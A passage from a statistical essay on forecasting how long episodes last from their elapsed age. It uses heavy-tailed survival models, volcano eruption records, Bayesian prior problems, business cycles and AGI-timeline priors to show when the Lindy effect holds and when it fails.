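|---|---|---|---|
| Soufrière Hills, plug-in | 10.5 | 35.2 | 131.0 |
| Soufrière Hills, Bayesian | 10.3 | 35.0 | 138.6 |
| Sinabung, plug-in | 1.2 | 3.9 | 14.7 |
| Sinabung, Bayesian | 1.2 | 4.2 | 16.7 |

The thousand curves also show how much the forecast depends on parameters that aren't known exactly. The chance that the Soufrière Hills eruption continues for more than ten years averages 75.5%, and is between 64.8% and 84.2% on 90% of the curves. For Sinabung the average is 33.7% and the range is 17.8% to 49.8%. Ten years is half as long as Soufrière Hills had already been erupting, but almost seven times as long as Sinabung had, so the Sinabung forecast extends further along the curve, where a small change in α makes more difference. Someone betting on Sinabung should still use 33.7%. The range indicates how much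 that figure might change with more data.

The choice between plug-in and Bayesian forecasts becomes important when there are few episodes. To see why, hold β fixed and use a prior for α proportional to 1/α. The posterior for α is then a Gamma distribution with shape n and rate X, where n is again the number of ended episodes and X = Σ ln(1 + t/β). Averaging the survival curve over it requires the same integral as the Gamma mixture and gives a chance of lasting another r years of

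(1 + L/X)^(−n), where L = ln(1 + r/(β + s)).

The averaged forecast gives long durations a higher probability than the plug-in forecast does, especially when few episodes have ended. If the plug-in forecast gives a 5% chance of exceeding some duration, the averaged forecast gives 5.1% with 163 ended episodes, and 9.6% with five ended episodes and the same estimate of α. If the plug-in chance is 1%, the averaged figures are 1.1% and 3.8%. The median changes much less, and with five episodes it is about 12% longer than the plug-in median.

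The far tail of the averaged forecast is heavier than any power law, because L grows only as the logarithm of r. This comes from the small chance that α is very close to zero, and it is a good reason not to quote the upper end of such a forecast. A plug-in forecast has a lighter tail only because it uses a single estimate of α and so ignores that chance. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which Bayesian predictions of extreme events did better than the alternatives in a variety of applications.

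### The sign of the shape parameter

The curve (1 + t/β)^(−α) is only the heavy-tailed part of the generalized Pareto family. The whole family is usually written as

S(t) = (1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ),

with a *shape parameter* ξ and a scale σ. If ξ is positive, this is the curve used for the volcanoes, with ξ = 1/α and σ = β/α. As ξ approaches zero, it becomes a constant hazard of 1/σ. If ξ is negative, no duration can exceed σ/|ξ|. The three hypothetical kinds of rule with which this discussion of durations began, the even spread over 48 months, the constant hazard and the heavy tail, have ξ equal to −1, 0 and 1.

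If total durations follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape ξ, the remaining duration of an episode that has lasted s months follows one with the same shape and scale σ + ξs. The median remaining duration is (σ + ξs)(2^ξ − 1)/ξ months, so each extra month of age changes it by 2^ξ − 1 months.

| ξ | Tail exponent α | Change in median remaining per month of age |
|---|---|---|
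| −1 | none | −0.50 months |
| −0.5 | none | −0.29 months |
| 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +0.41 months |
| 1 | 1 | +1 month |
| 1.54 (lava domes) | 0.65 | +1.91 months |

Within this family, the sign of ξ therefore determines whether there is a Lindy effect. Fitting the version with α and β assumes that ξ is positive, so the forecast of remaining time will lengthen with age even if the true hazard is constant or rising. A very large α makes this effect small but doesn't remove it. At α = 10, each month of age adds only 0.07 months to the forecast.

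This restriction does no harm for the lava domes. Their estimated ξ is 1.54, with a standard error of about 0.20 by the usual formula, (1 + ξ)/√n, which puts it nearly eight standard errors above zero. With five episodes and a truly constant hazard (ξ = 0), the same formula gives a standard error of 0.45, which is probably too low for so small a sample. Estimates of −0.5 and +0.5 would both be unremarkable in that case, but a forecaster who allows only positive values would see only the half of the possible estimates that suggest a Lindy effect.

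Wolpert and colleagues support their choice of model partly with a theorem from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large values. The usual reference is *Residual life time at great age* (de Haan and Balkema, 1974). The theorem, as Padoan and Rizzelli state it, concerns the remaining duration at age s, divided by a suitable scale that may depend on s. If the distribution of this ratio approaches a fixed distribution as s approaches the longest possible duration, that fixed distribution must be a generalized Pareto, with ξ positive, zero or negative.

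An earlier paper by de Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, shows where the family comes from. Let R(x) be the limiting probability that something very old lasts more than x further units, with the unit chosen to suit its age. After it has lasted y more units, it is older, so the suitable unit has changed by some factor A(y). Lasting y old units and then x new ones means lasting y + xA(y) old units in all, so

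R(y + xA(y)) = R(x)R(y).

The right-hand side stays the same if x and y change places, so the left-hand side must too. This requires y + xA(y) = x + yA(x), which holds for all x and y only if A(x) = 1 + cx for some constant c. The unit therefore changes linearly with age, just as σ becomes σ + ξs, with c corresponding to ξ. R is a power law when c is positive and an exponential curve when c is zero. De Haan's 1971 paper covers only durations with no upper limit, which rules out a negative c but not c = 0. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer a heavy tail to an exponential one, even for things that could in principle last forever.

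Even the sign of ξ in the limit does not determine how remaining time changes with age, because the scale can change in ways that ξ does not determine. If the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for old people, the distribution of remaining life approaches the exponential shape (ξ = 0) that a constant hazard would produce, but its scale keeps shrinking, so the remaining time keeps getting shorter.

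The theorem also applies only at great ages, not to the first six years. Yet 145 of the 163 ended eruptions lasted less than six years, and those eruptions largely determine the estimates of α and β. The reason to fit one curve from the first day is that it matches the data. The Gamma mixture can also justify it, if the forecaster is willing to believe that each eruption has a constant hazard and that these hazards follow a Gamma distribution.

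### A prior with an infinite total

Wolpert and colleagues wanted a prior that did not favour particular values, so they chose densities proportional to 1/α and 1/β. Each gives the same weight to every factor of ten, so β is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 years as between 10 and 100. Both densities have infinite totals, so neither is a true probability distribution. Statisticians call such priors *improper* and often use them anyway, because the data can still give the posterior a finite total. In this study the posterior's total is infinite however many eruptions the database contains, and the study's proof that it is finite is mistaken.

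As α and β grow together with their ratio α/β = λ fixed, the density for an ended eruption approaches λe^(−λt), and the probability that a running one lasts beyond t approaches e^(−λt). The likelihood therefore approaches that of a constant hazard λ, which is λ^n e^(−λT), where T is the total time observed. This limit may be very small, but it is positive. Substituting α = λβ turns the prior weight dα dβ/(αβ) into dλ dβ/(λβ). The integral of 1/β up to infinity is infinite, so the integral of the likelihood times the prior is infinite too.

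The published proof goes wrong at the end. It uses more general priors, with a density for α proportional to α^(a−1)e^(−bα), and reaches an expression containing (b + X)^(−a−n), where X is again the sum of the terms ln(1 + t/β). As β grows, X shrinks in proportion to 1/β. If b is greater than zero, this factor approaches a constant, and the rest of the expression falls quickly enough for the total to be finite. The proof then sets a and b to zero. The factor now grows as β^n, which cancels the β^(−n) in the rest of the expression and leaves 1/β, so the total is no longer finite. The peer-reviewed manuscript from Wolpert and colleagues repeats the proof without a correction.

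*Objective Bayesian Analysis for the Lomax Distribution* (Ferreira, Gonzales and colleagues, 2016) studies the same curve under another of its names and also states that this prior gives a valid posterior for any sample of two or more. Its argument shows only that the total is less than an infinite quantity, which doesn't establish that the total is finite. A later version by Ferreira, Ramos and colleagues, under the same title, proves instead that the posterior is invalid at every sample size.

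How much this matters depends on how badly a constant hazard fits. Capping β makes the posterior finite. For the lava domes, the eruptions of five years or more alone add up to 1,304 years, which is enough to show that the best constant-hazard model has a likelihood at least 10^54 times smaller than the best heavy-tailed one. The cap would need something like 10^54 digits before the region of large β held as much weight as the rest. A million-step simulation never gets near that region, so the reported forecasts are in effect those from a capped prior and don't need to be recomputed.

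With five episodes, the cap on β largely determines the forecast. Suppose five rules ended after 2, 5, 9, 16 and 28 months. A constant hazard, which the model approaches as β increases, fits these durations well, so the posterior weight does not fall towards zero at large β. Values of β below 100 months have about 0.9 units of weight in total, the range from 100 to 1,000 months has about one unit, and so does each further factor of ten. The share of the posterior with β above 100 months is therefore 51% if the cap is a thousand months, 81% if it is a million and 92% if it is a trillion. When β exceeds 100 months, a two-year-old rule has a median remaining duration at most 24% longer than a new one. Whether a rule's age appears to affect its remaining duration therefore depends on an arbitrary cap. As the cap rises, the forecast approaches that of a constant hazard, even if the durations show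 signs of a heavy tail.

Northrop and Attalides (2015), in *Posterior propriety in Bayesian extreme value analyses using reference priors*, warn that simulations from an invalid posterior can look reasonable. They also prove that a single completed duration is enough to make the posterior valid if the prior for ξ is a true probability distribution and the prior for σ is proportional to 1/σ. In their notation, the volcano prior is proportional to 1/(ξσ), and the part for ξ has an infinite total near ξ = 0, where the hazard is constant. Replacing that part with a bell curve centred on zero, for example, removes the problem and also allows negative values of ξ.

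Another remedy is the Jeffreys prior, which a standard formula derives from the model itself. Ferreira and colleagues prove that it gives a valid posterior at any sample size, and they apply it to 46 repair times for an aircraft radio. The 95% interval for α runs from 1.2 to 9.2. If α is 1.2, each hour a repair has already taken adds about 46 minutes to the median time remaining. If α is 9.2, it adds about five. The strength of the Lindy effect is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly ten, even with 46 complete records of one kind of job.

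With only five episodes, therefore, even a valid prior for ξ can still dominate the forecast. The forecaster can at least state the prior, try two or three others and report how much the forecast changes. If every episode in the data is still running, a valid prior for ξ is not enough. A running episode gives only a minimum duration, and an enormous scale fits that as well as any other, so the 1/σ prior again gives an infinite total. Until at least one rule of the relevant kind has ended, the forecaster also has to supply a true probability distribution for the scale, which means saying in advance roughly how long such rules last.

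## How have forecasts from elapsed time turned out?

On 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared, Gott went through the shows listed in *The New Yorker* and phoned each theatre to ask when the show had opened. *How to Predict Everything* reports that the first 36 of these 44 shows to close all did so inside the 95% intervals he had calculated. Ord reports no miss among the 42 that had closed by 2016. Gott ran the same test on the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, and 94% of them left office within their intervals. (A few were still in power in 2016, so the figure assumes that none of them will stay past a hundredth birthday.)

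The intervals were very wide, though. Each ran from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age, a factor of about 1,500. A play that had been running for two years would have between 19 days and 78 years remaining. According to Caves, Gott also applied his rule to Britain's Conservative government, which was 14 years old in May 1993. The interval for its remaining time in power ran from about four months to about 550 years, and it lost power after four more years.

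Most of the upper limits were also still in the future. For any play that had been open for more than seven months in May 1993, the upper limit of 39 times its age fell past 2016, so the forecast could have failed by then only if the play had closed almost immediately. Someone who knew only that plays close at a constant rate and how long they run on average could give a 95% interval spanning a factor of about 146. That interval would be a tenth as wide as Gott's and should be right just as often.

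The world leaders are the better of the two tests because there are more of them. But the tally pools long-serving leaders with new ones, so, as with the "same again" guess, it should be about right whatever the distribution of durations. The 94% is therefore mainly evidence that May 1993 was an ordinary time to look at world leaders.

I give the Berlin Wall forecast even less weight. Gott put the chance that his range would be right at 50%, and its success led him to publish. If the Wall had come down in 1970, we would probably never have heard of the forecast.

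Narrower forecasts are right much less often. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* looks at the wheeled huts in which swimmers once changed at the beach, which lasted about 185 years. The forecast at any date is that the huts are halfway through their existence, so their total lifespan will be double their current age. That forecast was within 25% of the true total only between 1805 and 1851, a quarter of the time. The success rate would be the same for anything, because doubling the age comes that close only while a thing is between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through its life.

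### Two baseball clubs

A fairer test compares the rule with a rival forecast. In 1996 Gott predicted, with 95% confidence, that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would next win it between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, so the forecast was correct. But Caves points out that they had only a 10% chance of winning by then under Gott's rule, compared with 26% if each of the 30 clubs is given an equal chance every year.

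Caves made the same comparison in June 2008 for the Chicago Cubs, who had last won the World Series in 1908. Gott's rule gave a 50% chance that they would go another 99 years without a title. If every team were equally likely to win each year, the chance would be 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016.

The equal-chance model gave the year of the White Sox title about two and a half times the probability that Gott's rule did, and the year of the Cubs title about three times. Two droughts are a small sample, and people talk about these two because they were so long. Still, the equal-chance model ignores how long each drought had lasted and uses the number of clubs, which anyone can look up.

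### The volcano forecasts

Wolpert and colleagues forecast how much longer individual eruptions of known age would last, the kind of forecast Gott declined to bet on. In March 2015, they estimated a median of 35 more years for the Soufrière Hills eruption, with a 50% chance that it would last between 10 and 139 more years.

Soufrière Hills Volcano on Montserrat has produced no new lava since February 2010. *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, by Wadge, Voight and colleagues, lists five phases of lava extrusion up to that date. The longest gap between those phases was about 25 months. The present gap had reached 15 years and 9 months by November 2025, when the observatory's scientific advisory committee met. Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* (2025) reports that unrest remained low, the gas vents on the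 dome were cooling, and lava could still return in the longer term.

Wolpert and colleagues counted continuing unrest as part of an eruption. By that definition, this one was still running in November 2025, 10.7 years after the forecast. They had given that roughly a three-in-four chance, so the forecast looks fine by their own definition. It looks pointless if the eruption ended with the last lava, five years before the forecast, or in 2013, the CIA's date for the most recent eruption, because either way there was nothing left to predict.

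It is also hard to see how the forecast could have failed by now. If the lava never comes back, Wolpert and colleagues can say that the quiet of 2015 was not a pause, so the forecast did not apply.

The unrest may be poor evidence that the eruption is continuing. *Volcanic Hazard Assessment for an Eruption Hiatus, or Post-eruption Unrest Context* (2020) mentions that some of it could be the Earth's crust slowly adjusting to magma that arrived years ago. The study assumes that avalanches of hot rock and gas from the dome occur at a constant average rate until the eruption ends, at an unknown time. It takes the probabilities for that time from the heavy-tailed record of past eruptions. A long period without avalanches then means either that the eruption is over or that the rate is very low. Even the quietest earlier periods, averaged together with the current gap, implied about 17 avalanches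 a year, and at that rate seven years without one would be practically impossible. For such a gap to be plausible during a continuing eruption, the rate would have to be below about 0.2 a year.

A simplified calculation shows how fast silence builds up as evidence that the eruption is over. Suppose someone thought in 2013 that the eruption was equally likely to be over or to be continuing at an average of 0.2 avalanches a year. Seven years without an avalanche would have a probability of 1 if it were over and e^(−1.4), or about 0.25, if it were continuing. After those seven years, the probability that it is over would have risen from 50% to 80%.

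In March 2015, the eruption on Montserrat was almost 20 years old, which suggested that it would go on for decades. The pause was five years old, which suggested, by the same reasoning, that it would go on too. Gott's rule gave the pause a 32% chance of lasting until November 2025, while an average based on the four earlier pauses would have given it less than one in a thousand. For someone on Montserrat wondering whether lava would return, the age of the pause was probably a better guide than the age of the eruption, and monitoring instruments are better than either. Discover Montserrat's *Scientific Report Confirms Montserrat’s Volcano Remains in a State of Unrest* (2025) quotes the committee's estimate that a worker in the main exclusion zone faces a yearly risk of death from the volcano of less than three in a million.

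The Sinabung forecast is easier to score. Its median was about 4 years, with an even chance of between 1 and 17. The volcano erupted until the middle of 2018 and then went quiet. It exploded again in May and June 2019, and had another active period from August 2020 to the middle of 2021. The result is 3.3 years if the eruption ended in 2018, or a little over six if both quiet periods count as pauses. These figures fall on either side of the median, and both are well inside the range.

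Two volcanoes are weak evidence, but the study listed 14 ongoing eruptions. Its single curve for all volcanoes implies that about 11 of them would continue for at least another ten years, while a constant hazard estimated from the same records implies four to six. At least eight of the volcanoes were erupting in 2025: Popocatépetl, Reventador, Fuego, Ibu, Shiveluch, Semeru, Santa María and Merapi. Soufrière Hills also counts under the study's definition, which brings the total to nine. This is the best evidence here that a forecast from elapsed time can work, and it came from a model based on 177 past eruptions.

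### Do economic expansions die of old age?

Economists have asked the same question about expansions, the periods of growth between recessions. Commentators often say that a long expansion is "due" to end, which would mean that expansions become more likely to end as they age.

Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch (1990), in *A Nonparametric Investigation of Duration Dependence in the American Business Cycle*, found some evidence that US expansions before the Second World War became more likely to end as they aged, but little evidence of this in later expansions. Rudebusch, at the San Francisco Fed, revisited the question in *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?* (2016), when the expansion that began in June 2009 was nearly seven years old. He found that an expansion of 80 months had about the same chance of ending soon as one of 40 months. The 2009 expansion lasted another four years,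 reaching a record 128 months, and ended because of the pandemic rather than its age.

The official dates of the 12 expansions that ended between 1945 and 2020 give a rough picture of the hazard. (The expansion that began in April 2020 is left out.)

| Age of expansion | Endings | Months observed | Hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 years | 3 | 396 | 0.8% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 4 | 155 | 2.6% |
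| After 5 years | 5 | 219 | 2.3% |

These expansions show no Lindy effect and no clear sign of ageing. Three ended before the age of three and nine ended after it, so very young expansions seem safer, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven if the hazard were constant. From the fourth year on, the rate is practically flat. The median remaining duration was 52 months for a new expansion, 37 months for one that had passed three years and 46 months for one that had passed five.

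The difference between the two eras worries me more. Governments and central banks began to manage the economy in new ways after the war, and the relation between age and the chance of ending seems to have changed with them. A forecaster in 1950 who carefully estimated that relation from a century of records would have found a pattern that was about to change. Even 75 years of postwar data include only a dozen endings.

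### How people guess

People often make such forecasts without a model. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum tested how well they do it. They asked questions such as how long a man will live given his current age, or how much a film will earn in total given its earnings so far. They then compared the typical answer with a Bayesian calculation based on real records of the quantity in question.

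People's answers changed with the domain in roughly the right way, and nobody seems to have applied a single Lindy rule to everything. For lifespans and the running times of films, which cluster around an average, people guessed something near that average until the elapsed time came close to it. For film earnings and the lengths of poems, which have heavy tails, they multiplied the figure they were given. For the reigns of pharaohs, they added a roughly constant amount, which was the right pattern, but they overestimated how long pharaohs reigned.

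This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, it concerns the median answer of a group, and Mozer and colleagues replied in 2008 that a group can produce such medians even if each member remembers only a few examples. Second, the benchmark calculation includes the same extra factor, one divided by the total duration, that Caves rejects in Gott's Bayesian argument. The factor makes little difference for lifespans. With a tail exponent of 1, however, the median remaining duration should equal the elapsed time, but the benchmark puts it at only 0.41 times the elapsed time. Answers close to the benchmark are therefore not always close to the best forecast.

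In those experiments people knew the elapsed time and little else. Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, studied people who could follow the event as they forecast it. In 401 forecasts, 39 users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak in Virginia. Orr counts the wave from 29 November 2021, and it peaked 45 days later, on 13 January.

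For most of that time the forecasters placed the peak somewhat too late. They moved their forecasts earlier while cases were growing fast and later when growth slowed, which makes sense for an epidemic, since a virus that spreads quickly soon runs out of people to infect. By about 7 January, six days before the peak, they were no longer placing it too late. The "same again" rule would have put the peak on 15 February.

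A model that uses only the elapsed time cannot describe this behaviour. Orr's example is a train passenger who says after 41 minutes that the trip will take 50 in all, and repeats the answer after 47 and 49 minutes. The model can give that constant answer only if the passenger's idea of a typical trip shrinks from 50 minutes to 44 and then to 32 (the exact figures depend on the narrow distribution that Orr assumes). A real passenger presumably repeats the answer after seeing the outskirts of the town. In the Virginia data, large gaps of this kind appeared only when the predicted peak was less than five days away. The study is small, a few very active users made many of the forecasts, and Orr calls its conclusions provisional. Even so, it comes closest to directly observing forecasters who know an event's age and can also see the event itself, and they did not rely on the age.

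### Decades of research without AGI

Tom Davidson (2021) also used elapsed time in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, to estimate how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by a given date. AGI here means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Davidson set aside almost everything known about actual AI systems, so the main evidence left was that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded.

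Laplace's rule, with each year as a draw, is the obvious tool, but it gives absurd results at the start. It would have told the researchers of 1956 that they had a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower figure, which he chose by looking at how long other ambitious research goals had taken. His central choice was 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is then

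1/(300 + n).

By 2020, n was 64 and the yearly chance was 1 in 364, which gives about 4% by 2036. Laplace's original rule gives 20%. Davidson also tried counting draws by research effort or computing power. Both were growing fast, so each new year contains more draws than the last, which raises the chance. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100.

The 64 years had very little effect on this forecast. They lowered the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, while the choice of starting figure could change it by a factor of ten. The forecast depended mostly on the comparison with other research goals and on the decision about what to count as a draw.

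Later forecasts brought the expected date of AGI forward, whereas elapsed time alone would have pushed it back. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers surveyed in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. On Davidson's central figure, another year without AGI should have lowered the yearly chance from 1 in 366 to 1 in 367, pushing the date back slightly. But AI had changed between the two surveys, with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

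Davidson offered his figures as a starting point to combine with other evidence, so the shift does not refute them, but it gives an idea of how much weight they should get relative to that evidence. In December 2026 the calendar-year version of the formula gives a yearly chance of 1 in 370 and a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance by 2036 is lower than it was in 2020 because fewer years are left. I doubt that anyone who has followed the measurements by Kinniment and colleagues would now accept 2.6% as their forecast.

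## When does the heavy-tail assumption fail, and how does the failure show?

The lava dome forecasts have held up fairly well, but they were based on 163 finished eruptions. Someone forecasting when a law or a boom will end may have only five or ten finished cases, spread over decades in which much else changed. A heavy-tailed curve will often fit such a record, but so will several other explanations, and these can lead to very different forecasts for an episode that has already lasted a long time.

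### Too few endings

The standard error of the shape parameter ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n for n ended episodes, so it shrinks slowly as the record grows. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews the theory behind this formula and suggests using at least about 20 observations for any fit.

| Ended episodes | Standard error if ξ = 0 | Standard error if ξ = 1 |
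|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 163 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Suppose five episodes give an estimate of ξ = 0.4. That is within one standard error of both ξ = 0, a constant hazard where age has no effect, and ξ = 1, where each month of age adds a month to the median remaining duration. By the same standard-error formula, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 14 ended episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ξ of 1, and about 42 for a true ξ of 0.5.

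Those numbers are optimistic, because the formula holds only for large samples. Belzile and Davison warn that the estimates can be badly biased in small samples. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) illustrates the bias with 13,000 simulations, using samples of 20 to 50 observations, and most people forecasting how long a law will last will have fewer.

Even 29 finished eruptions were not enough to show that the durations of silica-rich lava dome eruptions have a heavy tail. The evidence for it comes from a single eruption that had not ended. In the data of Wolpert and colleagues, the finished eruptions all lasted less than ten years, and 26 lasted less than five. A constant hazard of 0.34 a year fits them well. But the thirtieth eruption, at Santa María in Guatemala, began in 1922 and was still running after 92 years. At that hazard, the chance of an eruption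 lasting that long is about 2 in 100 trillion.

Including Santa María changes the fit to a heavy tail with α = 1.89 and β = 5.04 years, so ξ = 0.53. This raises the median duration of a new eruption only from 2.0 years to 2.2, but it raises the median remaining duration of an eruption that has already lasted 20 years from 2 years to 11.

Wolpert and colleagues conclude that a heavy tail is needed, although the finished eruptions suggested otherwise. They are right that the constant hazard fails, but one eruption is weak evidence for the curve that replaced it. The estimate of 0.53 is less than two standard errors above zero. The new curve also implies that about four in thirty such eruptions last more than ten years, but only one did. If the curve were right, there would be a 9% chance, roughly, of seeing one or none last that long.

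Santa María may be a different kind of eruption. Many silica-rich domes grow from a depleted magma chamber, but Wolpert and colleagues mention a suggestion that rock falling into the vent cut Santa María's 1902 explosion short, which would have left far more magma behind. If so, Santa María is poor evidence about domes above depleted chambers. If the constant hazard of the other 29 eruptions applies to those domes, the median remaining life of a nine-year-old dome is about two years, compared with six under the heavy-tailed curve.

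Maximum likelihood allows one observation to have this much influence. *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010) gives the method's breakdown point as 1/n, the lowest possible, which means a single sufficiently extreme value can move the estimate any distance. The influence grows only with the logarithm of the value, so a large shift requires a very extreme value. Some methods limit the influence of outliers, but they're a poor remedy here. Santa María was a real eruption, not a recording error, and a method that discounted it would move the estimate back towards the constant hazard that the eruption had just refuted.

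### Learning the rate

When few episodes have ended, a forecast can have a heavy tail even if the durations do not. This can happen in the *common-rate model*, where all episodes of some kind share one constant hazard rate whose value is unknown. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, work out this model with a prior that is flat on the logarithm of the rate, so every factor of ten again gets the same weight. They wanted to remove the arbitrary choice of what counts as a draw in Laplace's rule.

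Let n be the number of episodes that have ended and T the total time observed, including the time that the current episode has lasted. The evidence turns the flat prior into a Gamma distribution with shape n and rate T. Averaging over it gives the chance that the current episode lasts another r months:

(1 + r/T)^(−n).

This is the generalized Pareto curve again, with n as its tail exponent. The median remaining duration is T(2^(1/n) − 1). Each further month the current episode survives adds one month to T and therefore 2^(1/n) − 1 months to the median.

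| Ended episodes | Months added to the median per month survived |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.07 |
| 163 | 0.004 |

A rule's age affects the forecast more when the forecaster knows less about the hazard. For example, suppose one earlier rule lasted 12 months and the present one has also lasted 12 so far. The median remaining duration is 24 months, and it will rise to 36 months in a year if the rule is still in force. If ten earlier rules had lasted 12 months each, the median would be 9.5 months now and 10.3 months in a year.

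If no episode has ended, n is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance of lasting forever. Sevilla and Erdil avoid this by counting one imaginary ending, which turns the formula into 1/(1 + r/T). For a single running episode, this is Gott's rule. They warn that adding the imaginary ending assumes very low hazards are unlikely, so the result is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

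Observing more endings removes the heavy tail of the common-rate model, but not a heavy tail in the durations themselves. For lava domes, with 163 endings, the common-rate model would add about a day and a half to the median remaining time for each year that an eruption had already lasted. The heavy-tailed model fitted to the same eruptions adds 1.91 years.

It is a mistake to treat an early forecast as a discovery about the episodes. After one ending, the forecast grows by a month for each month a rule survives. Someone who still applies that ratio after ten endings will add twelve months to the forecast for every year of survival, but under the common-rate model the right addition is less than one month.

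### Mixing two eras

A forecaster with five episodes will want more, and the easiest way to get them is to look further back in time. Suppose episodes lasted 12 months on average in an earlier era and 3 months in a later one, with a constant hazard within each era, and the forecaster pools equal numbers from both.

At the start, the pooled hazard is 0.21 a month, the average of 1/12 for the earlier episodes and 1/3 for the later ones. After six months, 61% of the earlier episodes are still running but only 14% of the later ones, so most of the survivors are from the earlier era and the average hazard has fallen to 0.13. After a year it is below 0.10. The pooled median remaining duration rises from 3.9 months for a new episode to 6.4 months for one that has lasted six months.

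An episode that began in the later era has a hazard of 0.33 a month at every age, so none of this applies to it. Its median remaining duration is always 2.1 months, and the pooled forecast at six months is three times as long.

The arithmetic is the same as for the 200 rules, half of them fragile and half sturdy, where the growing forecast was correct. In that case nobody could tell which rules were fragile, so a rule's survival was evidence that it was sturdy. But anybody can look up when an episode began, and once its start date is known, its survival to six months is no further evidence about which era it belongs to.

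Pooling can even hide ageing. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, mix components that wear out with components that don't. In one example, 95% of the components have a hazard that rises with the square of their age and 5% have a low constant hazard. The pooled hazard rises at first, then starts to fall once only a tenth of the components that wear out are left. In another, 30% of the components have a constant hazard, and the pooled hazard starts to fall while half of the ageing ones are still working. The reversal can happen even when the ageing components' hazard grows exponentially, as long as a few members of the group do not age at all.

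Gurland and Sethuraman compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. They wrote the paper to warn people who pool data to get a larger sample, which anyone with a short record is tempted to do.

Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, gives a practical example of how pooling can hurt performance. He studied how long recorded facts stay current, using the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records. A blood pressure reading is out of date within hours or months, while a genetic test result may hold for life. A system that discounted all facts at the same rate performed 18 times worse than one that ignored their age.

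After sorting the facts into groups that behave alike, Karhade still found that older facts were less likely to be replaced in every Wikipedia group and in nine of the ten patient groups. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which were more likely to be replaced the longer a patient had been on them. The pattern in the other groups could be a real Lindy effect, or each group could still mix facts with different hazards. The patient records are weaker evidence than the Wikipedia ones because they come from a simulator, so their durations depend on its designers' choices.

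### Hazards that follow the calendar

An episode gets older as the date advances, so an effect of the date can look like an effect of age. Suppose every rule of some kind has a hazard of 0.3 a year today, and that this hazard grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, perhaps because a lobby against such rules is gaining money and members. The hazard then doubles about every 17 months. In r years it will be 0.3e^(0.5r), and the chance that a rule lasts that long is

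exp[−0.6(e^(0.5r) − 1)].

The rule's median remaining life is r = 2 ln(1 + ln 2/0.6), or about 1.5 years. If the hazard stayed constant instead of growing, the median would be 2.3 years. The rule's age isn't in the formula, so the answer is the same for a rule adopted last week and one adopted last century.

A heavy-tailed model can match today's hazard exactly and still give a very different forecast. With a tail exponent of 1 and a present hazard of 0.3 a year, the median remaining duration is 3.3 years, and it rises to 5.3 years if the rule survives two more years. In the calendar-driven case, the hazard rises over those two years, and a rule that survives them has a median of 0.7 years left.

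If a researcher follows only rules that began in the same year, no amount of data can separate the effect of age from the effect of date, because all the rules are the same age on any given date. A rising hazard could mean that rules become more likely to end as they age or that conditions are getting worse for all rules. A falling hazard could reflect a Lindy effect or calmer politics. Telling these explanations apart requires rules that began in different years. If old and new rules end at the same rate in any given year, and that rate changes from year to year, the date, not age, explains the pattern.

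Ord showed that the Lindy effect can hold even under some hazards that rise with age, but only because an episode's long survival is evidence that its hazard is low. A forecaster who can see other rules ending at a growing rate already has better evidence about the hazard they share, so Ord's result is no reassurance here.

The time of year can affect whether the heavy-tail assumption holds for dry spells. Doizé, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *A duration-augmented binary Markov chain for rainfall occurrence with long dry spells*, studied records since 1945 from about 200 weather stations in southern Europe and grouped dry spells by the season in which they began. In Palermo, Sicily, the estimated ξ was 0.32 for spells that began in spring, which is a clearly heavy tail, and 0.02 for spells that began in summer, which is practically a constant hazard.

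The season probably explains part of the difference. A spring dry spell that lasts long enough runs into the Sicilian summer, when rain is rare. Its chance of ending falls as it ages, but some of that fall is due to the time of year and would affect a spell of any age. Someone who knows it is the first of July may learn little more about when the spell will end from hearing that it began in April.

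Scheduled endings are the clearest case of a hazard that depends on the date. Suppose a two-year-old rule has the heavy-tailed survival function 1/(1 + t/24), where t is its age in months, and will expire in 18 months unless the legislature renews it. The curve alone gives a median of 48 more months and a 48/66, or 73%, chance that the rule reaches its expiry date. If the chance of renewal is then less than 69%, the median remaining life is exactly 18 months. The forecaster should therefore work on estimating the chance of renewal rather than refining the tail exponent.

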